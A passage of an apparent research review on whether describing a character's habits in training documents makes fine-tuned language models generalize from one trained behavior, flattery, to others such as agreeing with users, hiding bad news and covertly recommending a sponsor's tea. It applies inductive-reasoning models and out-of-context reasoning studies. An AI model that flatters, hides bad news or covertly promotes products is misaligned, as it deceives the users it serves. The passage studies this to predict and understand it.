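Marlo's four habits allow 16 extensions, since the model may or may not have each habit. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only three are possible: only the two habits that people call sycophancy, {F, G}, with a prior probability of .4; the three habits that please the user, {F, G, H}, with a probability of .3; and all four, also with a probability of .3. In a Bayesian model, documents work by changing the prior. Without them, hardly anything would connect the tea with the other habits, and the set of four would have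 a prior close to zero.

Fine-tuning on flattery and agreement is consistent with all three hypotheses. How strongly the learner then expects the model to hide bad news depends on how the learner assumes the examples were produced. Under strong sampling (Ransom, Perfors and Navarro, 2016, *Leaping to conclusions*), the examples are random draws from the behaviors the model has, so each draw has a probability of 1/2 under the first hypothesis, 1/3 under the second and 1/4 under the third. Under weak sampling, the process that produces the examples doesn't depend on which behaviors the model has, so the examples only rule out hypotheses that contradict them.

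| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of F and G under strong sampling | Posterior, strong sampling | Posterior, weak sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {F, G} | .4 | 1/4 | .66 | .40 |
| {F, G, H} | .3 | 1/9 | .22 | .30 |
| {F, G, H, R} | .3 | 1/16 | .12 | .30 |
| Probability of H | .6 | | .34 | .60 |

Strong sampling favors small sets because drawing only flattery and agreement from a model with all four habits would be a coincidence. After flattery alone, the probability of hiding bad news is .47, and adding agreement lowers it. The same reasoning explains why three kinds of bear supported an inference to buffalo less strongly than one kind did.

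Ransom and colleagues tested this explanation on 538 adults by varying only what they believed about the second example. A second bear made participants less confident that lions had the property if they believed an earlier player had picked it to be helpful, but this effect disappeared among those who believed it came from a face-down deck of cards. The effect changed gradually across conditions, which fits a mixed version of the model in which each example has a probability θ of being drawn from the extension. If θ were one half and Marlo's four habits were the only possible examples, the probability of hiding bad news would be .44.

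If the developer trains on flattery and the tea instead, only the set of four fits the training data, so the model hides bad news with probability 1 under either kind of sampling. The probability is that high because so many hypotheses were left out. Adding the set {F, G, R}, with a third of the full set's prior probability, lowers it to .63 under strong sampling and .75 under weak sampling.

The same simplification produces an even stranger result when the tea is the only trained behavior. The set of four is then the only hypothesis left, so training on the least typical habit brings out all the others. Adding a hypothesis that the model recommends the tea and does nothing else of the kind would prevent this. If that hypothesis had the same prior as the full set, training on the tea would bring out the other habits with a probability of only .20 under strong sampling. Heit's account of typicality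 likewise assumes that unusual animals have many properties that no other animal shares.

A Bayesian model's predictions depend heavily on the choice of hypotheses. Sanjana and Tenenbaum (2002), in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, derived their hypotheses from people's similarity ratings of ten mammals. A standard clustering method arranged the mammals in a tree with 19 clusters, and each hypothesis was either one cluster or a combination of two or three. The prior favored hypotheses with few clusters, while strong sampling favored hypotheses with few animals, so the best hypothesis balanced the two. The predictions were much worse when people's ratings were replaced with the animals' real evolutionary tree, or with clusters based on which words occur together in text. A text-based measure of similarity between behaviors could fail in the same way.

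Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, derive the prior from knowledge about the domain instead. They combine a structure, such as a tree of species, with a process that describes how a property spreads over it. Different properties call for different combinations. Told that cheetahs have a property, the model predicts that the animals likeliest to share it are:

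- lions, if the property is an enzyme and follows the family tree
- gazelles, if it is the ideal amount of sodium in the diet and goes with body weight
- giraffes, if it is being heavy enough to set off a trap, which anything heavier than a cheetah also is
- hyenas, if it is a disease that passes from prey to predator

Behaviors might need a similar variety of structures. A tree of related habits would suit flattery and agreement, while a scale from mild to extreme would suit hiding typing errors and hiding medical results. If documents attribute all four habits to a sponsorship deal, a causal structure with the deal as the common source might fit best.

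Medin and colleagues observe that this flexibility lets Bayesian models accommodate more of how people reason but makes them less able to predict it in advance. A modeler who can choose any prior could explain almost any pattern of spread after the fact. A fair test would fix the prior before fine-tuning, perhaps by asking the document-trained model how likely various characters are to have each set of habits.

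Fit to human judgments does little to distinguish the models. On five sets of arguments about mammals, Kemp and Tenenbaum's tree-based model had correlations of .85 to .96 with those judgments, and the similarity-coverage model, using people's own similarity ratings, had correlations of .88 to .95. A version of Heit's model that drew its prior from a list of known features had a correlation of .95 on one set but only .27 on another, so the Bayesian rule alone doesn't guarantee good predictions.

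### Predictions for fine-tuned models

The table applies each model to choices that a developer might make.

| Question | Similarity-coverage | Feature overlap | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which untrained behaviors appear most? | Those most similar to a trained one | Those with the largest share of their features in the trained ones | Those in most of the probable extensions |
| Does a typical trained behavior spread further? | Yes | Only if it shares more features | Yes, if the prior treats unusual behaviors as isolated |
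| Does a varied pair spread further than a similar pair? | Usually to the category as a whole; for one behavior it depends on α | Yes, if both share features with the untrained behavior | Yes, because it rules out narrow extensions |
| What does adding a similar behavior do? | Small gain or none | Small gain or none | Can reduce spread to more distant behaviors under strong sampling, but not under weak sampling |
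| What does adding a very different behavior do? | Can reduce spread by widening the category | Gain or no change | Usually a gain |
| Is spread equal in both directions? | No, it is stronger from typical to unusual | No, it is stronger from richly to sparsely described | Yes with a tree; no with a scale from mild to extreme |
| What do the documents contribute? | A category that includes all the habits | A shared feature | A higher prior for the whole set |

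All three models predict that similar behaviors appear together, so finding that training on flattery also increases agreement would not favor any of them. Adding a second, similar behavior to the training data is a more informative test. Strong sampling predicts that a model trained on flattery and agreement will hide bad news less often than one trained on flattery alone, a result that the feature model and the similarity-coverage model can't easily explain. The total number of examples must be the same in both cases, or the difference could come from more training.

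Asymmetries could also distinguish the models, but the experimenter has to measure how typical each habit is and how richly the documents describe it beforehand. The two probably go together in most sets of documents, because authors write more about a character's central habits. To tell them apart, the documents would have to describe a typical habit briefly and an unusual one at length.

### How training sets may break the assumptions

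The most doubtful assumption is about sampling. A fine-tuning set may contain a thousand examples of flattery, and it's not obvious whether they count as one premise or a thousand. Under strong sampling, if each example counted as a separate draw, ten examples would reduce the probability of hiding bad news to about .01, and a thousand would leave practically no chance of spread beyond the smallest set. Hahm and colleagues found that behaviors do spread after training on about a thousand examples of one behavior, so this version of the model is probably wrong for fine-tuning.

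Developers usually calculate the training loss only on the model's responses and take the prompts as given, which also suggests weak sampling. When a user asks for an opinion on an essay, a character with all four of Marlo's habits would flatter as readily as one who only flatters. The training responses are equally likely under both characters, so the examples give no reason to prefer the narrower one. By this argument, the probability of hiding bad news after training on flattery and agreement would be .60, and more examples of the same kind would not lower it. Long training could still narrow the behavior for other reasons, for instance if the model learns details that all the examples share.

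Training sets also contain evidence against behaviors, often unintentionally. If developers mix in ordinary conversations in which the assistant recommends several brands of tea, the hypothesis that it has all of Marlo's habits becomes much less likely. In the three-hypothesis example, ruling out the tea habit would reduce the probability of hiding bad news from .60 to .43 under weak sampling. Conversations in which the assistant reports bad news plainly would reduce it to zero. Kemp and Tenenbaum's model treats negative examples the same way as positive ones, but the other two models' formulas, as written, do not include them. An experimenter who mixes in ordinary conversations to keep a model coherent may therefore suppress the spread that the experiment is meant to measure.

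All three models also assume that the learner accepts the premise completely. But a fine-tuned model may flatter in only 60 percent of its responses, and comparing two trained behaviors is unfair if the model has learned one better than the other. The experimenter can train until both behaviors appear at the same rate, though this may take different amounts of training.

Finally, none of the formal models predicts an expression rate. A probability of .34 that the fine-tuned model hides bad news might mean that it does so in 34 percent of responses, if each response in effect comes from a character sampled from the posterior. It might also mean that the fine-tuned model never does so, if it always plays the most probable character, who in that example has only the first two habits. Until someone establishes how predicted strength translates into behavior, the formal models can only predict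 which untrained behaviors will appear more often than others.

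## Language models tested on property induction

Researchers have used two designs to test language models on the same kinds of argument that psychologists give to people. In one, the experimenter states the premise in the prompt, for example that robins can dax (a made-up verb), and checks what the model predicts about sparrows. In the other, the experimenter trains the model on the premise, so that it is stored in the weights (the parameters that training adjusts), and then asks about sparrows without mentioning robins.

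Training the premise into the weights is closer to fine-tuning a model on Marlo's flattery, but most of the evidence comes from prompts, which are easier to test and work even with models whose weights are secret. The two designs could easily give different results, because a model can directly compare a premise in its prompt with the conclusion, whereas a premise in the weights matters only if the updates that stored it also changed what the model predicts about other cases.

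### Typicality in early models

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested a range of small early models, including GPT-2 and BERT. They took the strength of an argument to be the log-probability that a model assigns to the conclusion after reading the premise:

strength = log p("All birds can dax" | "Robins can dax")

If typicality matters, this should be higher for robins than for penguins. The researchers combined 565 items from ten categories, such as tools, fruit and sports, with nonsense properties to make 12,180 arguments.

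The raw scores were misleading because a model that has just read "can dax" tends to repeat it whatever the subject is. Misra and colleagues measured this tendency by pairing premises with the wrong category, such as a premise about birds with a conclusion about all fruits. They also shuffled the words of the premise to measure how much a model was reacting only to individual words. These two factors explained 43 percent of the variation in the scores. After they were removed, typicality still had a modest effect on the scores, which correlated with people's typicality ratings at .27 to .45. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

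Experiments on fine-tuned behavior have a similar problem. A model trained on flattery may start every reply with a compliment, and a judge could mistake this for another habit. The equivalent of the wrong-category test would be measuring a few habits that the documents don't attribute to Marlo. If those become more common too, an increase in Marlo's habits is only weak evidence that the documents had an effect.

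### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared with people

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* covers 11 of the effects that Osherson and colleagues described. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Han and colleagues generated 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. In each pair, one argument should be stronger according to the earlier research. The analysis included 110 people, who each compared 66 pairs. GPT-4 compared all 792 and was told to write down its reasoning first. The researchers tried four prompts and reported the results of the best one, which probably overstates GPT-4's performance a little.

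The table shows the number of domains, out of three, with a statistically reliable preference for the predicted argument. A "general" argument has a conclusion about the whole category, and a "specific" one about another member of it.

| Effect | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 3 |
| Typicality | 3 | 3 |
| Narrower conclusions are stronger | 3 | 3 |
| More premises, general | 3 | 3 |
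| More premises, specific | 1 | 3 |
| Diversity, general | 0 (reversed in 1) | 2 |
| Diversity, specific | 0 (reversed in 1) | 0 |
| Weakening by an added premise, general | 3 | 2 |
| Weakening by an added premise, specific | 2 | 0 (reversed in 3) |
| Asymmetry | 1 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 1 | 0 (reversed in 1) |

GPT-3.5 showed the predicted preference in only 2 of the 33 combinations of effect and domain. Its answers often depended on superficial features of the prompt, such as which argument came first. An earlier study by the same team presented arguments in both orders and did find effects of similarity and typicality in GPT-3.5.

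GPT-4 preferred diverse premises for general conclusions about mammals and birds, as textbooks say people do, but surprisingly, the people in this experiment did not. Han and colleagues suspect that their participants saw so many different animals and vehicles that they barely noticed the differences within a pair. They also note that GPT-4's training data probably included the original paper by Osherson and colleagues and many discussions of it. GPT-4 may therefore have learned from these texts that diverse evidence is better, without relying on diversity when it generalizes. The effect also disappeared when the conclusion was about a single animal, and a developer asking whether a model will hide bad news needs a similarly specific conclusion, about a single behavior.

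GPT-4 also differed from people when a premise came from outside the category. People tend to think that adding orangutans weakens an argument from flies to bees, but GPT-4 reliably preferred the longer argument in all three domains. In its reasoning, it often wrote that more examples must make a conclusion stronger. Han and colleagues suggest that people assume someone chose the premises to be helpful, while GPT-4 may not consider where they came from. This would put GPT-4 closer to weak sampling than to strong sampling. But GPT-4 was not consistent, since it usually judged that adding rabbits weakens an argument from crows and peacocks to all birds.

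In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100. The benchmark was the similarity-coverage model, using people's similarity ratings and a weight α of one half. GPT-4 predicted people's ratings of specific arguments nearly as well as the benchmark did. It did worse on general arguments, and its ratings of single-premise arguments about all mammals were uncorrelated with people's. The older GPT-3.5 did better on these single-premise arguments. Han and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards responses people prefer, may have discouraged GPT-4 from drawing broad conclusions from little evidence. A chat version of GPT-3.5 stayed neutral or called the answer difficult to determine in almost a quarter of its responses to general arguments.

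Asking a model is an unreliable way to predict the effects of fine-tuning, because its answers can reflect a caution unrelated to how training would change its weights. For example, a cautious assistant may decline to guess whether a flatterer also hides bad news.

Asking a model only for similarity ratings may be safer than asking it to rate the arguments. GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at over .6 in all three domains. In some cases, the similarity-coverage formula applied to these ratings predicted people's judgments better than GPT-4's own ratings of the arguments did. A developer could likewise ask the model how similar Marlo's habits are and calculate the argument strengths separately.

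All these arguments used an unspecified "property P". Han and colleagues also tried a few examples with other properties and found signs that GPT-4 would struggle to capture many of the ways people's judgments depend on the property, such as whether it concerns anatomy or behavior. They did not test this systematically.

### Similarity and category membership

A description of Marlo puts the tea habit in the same category as flattery without making the two any more alike, so it matters whether models rely on category membership or on similarity. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) separated the two in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, using four small instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. A typical question was whether robins are daxable, given that birds are. For each category, they used its members and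 an equal number of non-members, with half of the non-members as similar to the category as possible and half as dissimilar as possible.

The models answered between 79 and 90 percent of questions in line with category membership. But they were also more likely to say yes when an item was similar to the category, whether or not it was a member. If they had relied only on membership, they would have said yes to penguins as readily as to robins and no to bees as readily as to cabinets. On average, Llama 3 leaned toward yes for similar non-members under one of the two measures of similarity.

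That measure came from experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects, and it correlated at .59 to .68 with the models' tendency to say yes. The other measure, based on the contexts in which words occur, correlated at only .26 to .42. The two comparisons used partly different pairs, and some of the correlation must arise because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members are. Still, the difference is another reason to doubt that a text-based measure would capture the right kind of similarity between behaviors.

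Rodriguez and colleagues then looked inside the models for the information that one thing is a kind of another. They trained a procedure to find a part of the internal activity that, when copied from one question to another, changed the answer as if the membership had changed. At the best location in each model, this worked for 80 to 85 percent of a balanced set of pairs. The success rate fell to 63 to 67 percent on difficult pairs, made up of members unlike their category and non-members that resemble it. With the word-based measure it fell less, from 86–90 percent to 81–85 percent. The researchers conclude that similarity and membership are entangled in these models.

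If the same is true of behaviors, putting the tea habit under Marlo's heading would help it spread, but not as much as it would help habits that already resemble flattery. The feature-based model predicts the opposite.

### Generalizing from a single example

Marlo's developer trains only one behavior, so generalization from a single case is especially important. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied this with the number game. The player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges whether other numbers up to 100 belong to the same concept. The concept may be a rule (even numbers) or a range (numbers close to these). They gave 255 sets of examples to OpenAI's o1-mini, an older reasoning model, and compared its answers with existing data from people.

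A Bayesian model fitted to the answers of both people and o1-mini has a parameter for how much weight the player gives to rules in advance, where 1 means that only rules count. The best-fitting value was .9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. This difference is small, but it is consistent with o1-mini's answers, which showed little of people's tendency to accept numbers near the examples.

The difference was much clearer after a single example. When people saw only the number 15, they thought nearby numbers and numbers that fit a rule, such as multiples of 5, might also belong. o1-mini mostly accepted 15 and nothing else. It generalized better with more examples, and with four its answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's predictions as people's were.

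A version of the model without prior probabilities fitted o1-mini best and people worst. Such a learner picks the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable. Under strong sampling, this is always the smallest set that contains them, so the learner infers nothing beyond a single example. A model fine-tuned only to flatter would, if it generalized this way, show none of Marlo's other habits. But Hahm and colleagues found that behaviors do spread after training on only one, so this result from prompts does not carry over directly to training.

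It also doesn't describe every model. DeepSeek-V3 largely failed to generalize beyond the examples, while Llama 3 sometimes accepted nearly every number and sometimes none. o1-mini and the other models tested are much less capable than those of late 2026.

### The wording of the premise

The wording of a premise can matter as well as its content. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeats an experiment in which children and adults extended a property to a new bear most readily after hearing that all bears have it, less readily after hearing that "bears" have it, and least readily after hearing that some bears do. Unqualified statements such as "bears have it" are called generics, and they tolerate exceptions.

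The researchers first checked whether each model could recognize the objects in the pictures and interpret "all" and "some" correctly. Of ten models that accept text and images, only the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL passed. Both showed the human order across 100 categories, with and without pictures. Generic statements had less effect for inanimate objects than for animals. In the middle layers of the larger model, the representation of "every" was close to that of "all", and "certain" was close to "some", so the model was not just reacting to particular words.

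Document authors might therefore get different results from "assistants made by this company recommend the tea" and "some assistants made by this company recommend the tea". However, these are small models, and the statement was in the prompt. The experiment does not show that the difference persists when a model learns the statement through training.

### Training a new property into the weights

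Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, trained the premise into the models' weights. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models of a few hundred million parameters that learn by filling in missing words. These models don't answer questions, so the researchers first trained them to label sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false.

They then taught a model that, for example, a robin can dax, updating its weights until it labeled the sentence correctly. After that they froze the weights and measured how far the property had spread to a set of n other animals:

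generalization score = (1/n) × Σ log p(true | "animal i can dax")

The researchers restored the original weights after each trial. They ran 2,400 trials per model, using mammals, birds, insects, fish, mollusks and reptiles, and taught the property for one to five animals at a time.

All three models extended the property more strongly to other members of the same category than to outsiders, even when the outsiders were the animals whose names the model represented most similarly. The scores also increased with the number of animals in the training set.

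The models also leaned toward "true" when the new property was applied to unrelated animals. Average scores for these animals ranged from roughly −0.6 to −0.2, which corresponds to probabilities of about 55 to 80 percent. This is probably because the property only appeared in true sentences. Behavior fine-tuning has the same bias if every example shows the behavior. In that case, we should expect some spread to everything, and the category only determines where there is more of it.

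Misra and colleagues also compared the effects of category membership and shared features. The more properties two sets of animals had in common, the more the language models extended the new property from one set to the other, as the feature-based model predicts. But six animals, including the dolphin, the whale and the snail, share more properties with another category than with their own. The language models still extended the new property more within these animals' official categories, treating dolphins as mammals, for example, despite their resemblance to fish.

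This is evidence that models use categories as well as lists of features, but it is not conclusive, because people produced the lists and the models may represent other features that dolphins share with mammals. The models' training data also included a great deal of text about real animals, so nobody can say which facts produced the category.

### An invented taxonomy

Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing eight animals, which they arranged in a tree with two groups of four, each divided into two pairs. Two animals share six properties if they form a pair, four if they only belong to the same group of four, and two otherwise. The training text contains only facts about individual animals, in varied sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", and never mentions the groups.

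To test induction, the researchers gave one creature an additional "probe" property and left that property out of all sentences about the creature's partner, the target. They gave each of the six other creatures its own "control" property. If the model has learned which creatures are paired, it should assign a higher probability to the target having the probe property than to the target having any of the control properties.

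They added these facts to the continued pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). For 5,000 training steps, 4 of the 32 text sequences in each batch contained invented facts, and the rest came from the model's original training data. The facts made up about 2 to 4 percent of the text. Unlike the 2022 experiment, this one used only ordinary next-token prediction, with no training on true/false questions.

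The main measure is the induction advantage:

induction advantage = average over templates of [log p(P | E) − average over i of log p(Cᵢ | E)]

Here E is the target, P is the probe property and the Cᵢ are the six control properties. The templates are 12 sentence openings containing the creature's name, 10 of which did not occur in training. If a model gave the probe property a probability of 4 percent and each control property 1 percent, the advantage would be log 4, or about 1.4. A value of zero would mean that the property spread no more within a pair than across pairs. The comparison is fair because the control properties appeared in training as often as the probe property, but with less closely related creatures.

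The models gave the highest probability to facts they had seen, a lower probability to the target having the probe property, and the lowest to the control properties. So a property learned for one creature spread mainly to its partner, though no sentence had directly linked the two creatures.

When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the advantage disappeared, so it came from those properties and not from, for instance, a chance resemblance between names. The test is somewhat imprecise because the target has only shared properties in their design, and removing them would leave nothing about the target in the text. A stricter version would give each creature the same number of facts, with no fact shared between creatures.

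The models' internal representations also reflected the tree. The researchers took each creature's representation from a layer at or slightly past the middle of the network and grouped the most similar ones step by step. This recovered the whole tree in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and nearly all of it in the 160-million-parameter Pythia. The same procedure had not found the tree before training.

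In Marlo's case, the creatures correspond to habits, and the probe property corresponds to "the model does this". The shared properties are whatever the documents say the habits have in common. If the analogy holds, the documents should mention all four habits and also give them several things in common, such as the same motive, circumstances and effect on users.

### Pretraining, model size and competing categories

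The strength of the effect depended on the model as well as the text. Sobotka and colleagues started from many points in the original training of the 160-million-parameter Pythia and the smaller OLMo 2. With a few exceptions, models that had already been trained on more ordinary text showed a larger induction advantage, even though that text contained nothing about the creatures.

The advantage was smaller in larger models. It was largest in the smallest Pythia model, and larger in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version. This may be because a large model can quickly memorize each fact separately, while a small one has to learn more efficiently by using what the creatures have in common. Consistent with this, larger Pythia models memorized the facts faster but generalized more slowly.

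The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the results don't establish that descriptions have little effect on the largest current models. The trend would have to continue far beyond the data. Every model also saw the same amount of invented text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data, and a large model might only need more exposure before it generalizes. But a model's ability to recite Marlo's habits is not evidence that the habits are connected in its weights, because good recall and weak generalization went together.

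The researchers also taught some models a second tree, which used the same creatures but separated the old partners. These models gradually lost the first set of pairs and learned the new pairs less well than models that had never been trained on the old ones.

This could make the tea habit harder to bring out, because pretraining text already associates flattery with agreement and product recommendations with advertising, and the documents about Marlo have to compete with these associations. The parallel with the experiment is loose, because the experiment's new tree directly contradicted the old one, while the documents add a new category without denying that the old ones exist.

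In one of two further tests that combined training with prompts, the models learned only the shared properties during training, and the probe and control properties appeared only in the prompt. The models still extended the probe property to the right partner, so categories stored in the weights can guide inferences about information in the prompt.

In one test, the models' weights favored one partner for a creature, and the prompt listed facts that suggested another. As the prompt repeated these facts, the models switched to the partner it suggested. So if an experimenter tests a fine-tuned model with a prompt that describes another assistant at length, the description could hide an effect of the fine-tuning documents that a plain prompt would have shown.

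The taxonomy was small and regular, with no exceptions, and the training text repeated its facts in every batch. With sparser repetition, the models failed to learn even the stated facts. In a much larger batch, where the invented facts made up only about 0.1 percent of the text, the order of the three probabilities stayed the same, but the differences between them took longer to emerge. The models soon forgot the facts once they stopped appearing, so fine-tuning on behavior after document training might erase the category it is supposed to use unless the developer keeps some of the documents in the training mixture.

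### What remains open about behavior

Both experiments that trained a model's weights tested whether a property stays within its category, but neither tested typicality or diversity. Misra and colleagues varied how many animals they trained on, but not how different the animals were from each other. Sobotka and colleagues taught the probe property for one creature at a time, and no creature in their perfectly balanced tree is more typical than another.

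The invented tree would make a good test of diversity, though. Call the creatures in one group of four A1 to A4, with A1 and A2 as a pair, and those in the other group B1 to B4. An experimenter could teach the probe property for either A1 and A2 or A1 and B1, and then measure it for A3. In both cases the premise closest to A3 has four properties in common with it, so the similarity term is the same. The formal models differ in what they predict:

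- Similarity-coverage predicts more spread from A1 and B1. If similarity is the share of the six properties that two creatures have in common, this pair's coverage of the eight creatures is .83, compared with .58 for A1 and A2.
- Feature overlap predicts no difference, because neither A2 nor B1 adds a feature that A3 has and A1 lacks.
- Bayesian inference over the groups in the tree predicts more spread from A1 and B1, because only the full set of eight contains both.

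Such an experiment would still be about facts. A model that predicts that a creature "chubbles bragely" is describing the creature's behavior without adopting it. Similarly, a model could learn from documents that assistants who flatter also hide bad news, and say so when a user asks, but still report bad news plainly itself. For the description of Marlo to affect its behavior, the model would also have to treat it as applying to its own replies.

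The training examples are also less explicit. In both experiments on weights, each training sentence names the animal and the property, and the test sentence repeats the property word for word. But a set of flattering replies contains neither the word "flattery" nor the name Marlo. Before Marlo's other habits can become relevant, the model has to recognize the replies as an example of something it has only read about.

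Finally, these experiments used blank properties, such as daxing, about which the model had no prior knowledge. Post-training, however, often discourages habits such as hiding bad news, and a category that changes the model's predictions about daxing may be too weak to overcome that training.

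## How a description in training data becomes behavior

Suppose the developer trains a model on the documents about Marlo and then on flattery alone, and the model starts to recommend the tea. For the documents to have caused this, two inferences seem necessary, one from the flattering replies to Marlo, a character who flatters, and one from Marlo to the character's other behaviors, which include recommending the tea. The model need not write down either inference, as long as training changes its output as if it had made both.

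This is a case of out-of-context reasoning, which Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is currently processing. In his example, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it answers immediately, it has presumably combined two facts internally. The reasoning can also happen earlier, during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent what many documents have in common.

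### From a character to its behavior

The second inference has been easier to study, because an experimenter can name the character in the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with one task. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of these seven chatbots' replies, and then prompted the models with a chatbot's name and a question in English. To answer as Pangolin, a model has to retrieve the description, treat the reply it is about to write as Pangolin's, and write in German, which it learned in pretraining.

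The first attempt, which used 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot as training data, failed. The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6 percent across the seven tasks, compared with 2 percent before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring.

They then replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17 percent. A likely reason is that a model can learn to predict 300 copies of a sentence by memorizing the words, whereas 300 wordings have little in common except the fact. The researchers also tried adding three other chatbots with both descriptions and sample replies, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict replies. Without the paraphrases, these samples made no difference. With them, average accuracy reached 37 percent on one prompt, though it varied enormously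 between tasks:

| Chatbot | Described task | Accuracy of the largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Identifies the sentiment of a text | 10% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
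| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's task is the easiest, since the description contains the whole reply. Pangolin and Albatross have to depart from a model's normal behavior of answering correctly in the language of the question. If this explains the pattern, the tea habit might be the easiest of Marlo's habits to bring out, because the documents contain the brand name, and hiding bad news might be among the hardest.

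Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked in a new way. The ability to act on the descriptions improved more with model size than recall did. Mixing in ordinary web text did little harm, even when it made up 80 percent of the training data.

In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and separate documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. The best average score was 9 percent. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, even though the largest had never done so in the easier test above. Failure on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a description has had no effect.

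All these prompts identify a chatbot by its name or maker, unlike the prompts in the Marlo example. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the difference with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication but doesn't take any because he doesn't realize he is Brad Pitt. A model could likewise learn all about Marlo but recommend the tea only when asked to answer as Marlo.

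### Rewarding a described behavior

Another of their experiments is closer to behavior fine-tuning. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The prompt included the name Pangolin and a request, in English, for a film review. A positive review scored up to 1 point, and writing in German added 10. One model was trained on the descriptions of Pangolin, while a control model had the same training data without them.

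After 500 updates, the first model wrote in German 88 percent of the time. The control never earned the larger reward. The descriptions apparently made German replies likely enough to occur by chance, so training could reinforce them.

After this training, the model tended to write in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The training had turned a fact about Pangolin into a general habit. This experiment rewarded the described behavior directly, so it does not test whether a model would also adopt a character's other behaviors.

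### From behavior to a character

For the first inference, the model has to recognize what its training examples have in common. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on insecure code could report, "The code I write is insecure". In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No document identified the place, but the model could often say it was Paris and answer questions about its food. GPT-4 did better on the tasks given to both models, but the researchers describe the ability as unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns.

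A model already knows Paris from pretraining, but it knows Marlo only from the documents. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can identify such a character from examples of its behavior. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as rain for a wet lawn. They used Pangolin, a version of Albatross that gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, none of which demonstrated its behavior. The control models did not receive this training.

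In the first experiment, the prompt contained examples of behavior, such as a conversation in which the model's earlier replies were in German. The model then had to state its name and describe how it behaves. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without any examples.

The other results were negative. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after replies full of vowel-initial words than without them. It did not reliably identify Albatross either, and GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the inference for any chatbot. The models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot, so the difficulty seems to be in linking the behavior to the name.

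In the second experiment, the researchers trained the behavior into the weights. They had a model answer 1,000 questions in Axolotl's manner, without mentioning Axolotl, and sorted the replies by the share of words beginning with a vowel. They then ran seven rounds of fine-tuning on 50 replies each, starting with replies with a share of 30 to 40 percent and ending with 90 to 100 percent. After each round, they measured the share in the fine-tuned model's answers to 100 questions.

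The GPT-4o model trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50 percent after four rounds (200 replies). The control reached it only after all seven rounds (350 replies), which included the most extreme replies. In GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that describing a behavior in training data can make it easier to train, but it doesn't establish that the model inferred a character. The control's earlier training data didn't mention vowels, so the advantage could come from the mention of the behavior alone, not its link to Axolotl. A better control would be trained on text that describes the same behavior without attributing it to a chatbot.

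Imran and colleagues checked how often the model identified itself as Axolotl. The rate rose for the first two rounds, then declined steadily apart from a spike in round five. It was above its starting level in rounds one to five and below it in the last two. Training on vowels could favor "Axolotl" over "Pangolin" simply because "Axolotl" begins with a vowel, but the model used "Albatross", which also begins with a vowel, less as training went on.

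The later decline may be ordinary forgetting of the descriptions. As with the German film reviews, the behavior persisted while its connection to the character weakened. If Marlo's other habits depend on that connection, they could appear early in fine-tuning and then fade. An experimenter who tested only the final model would then miss them.

### How strongly a behavior points to a character

Some behaviors identify a character better than others. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the model gives a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is Marlo, 9 percent that it is some ordinary flatterer, and 0.1 percent that it is an advertiser for Marlo's brand of tea. (These figures are invented too.) Suppose also that each character always shows its own habits and that nobody else shows them. By Bayes' rule, the two kinds of training would then lead to very different conclusions:

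- After flattery: P(Marlo) = .01 / (.01 + .09) = .10
- After recommending the tea: P(Marlo) = .01 / (.01 + .001) = .91

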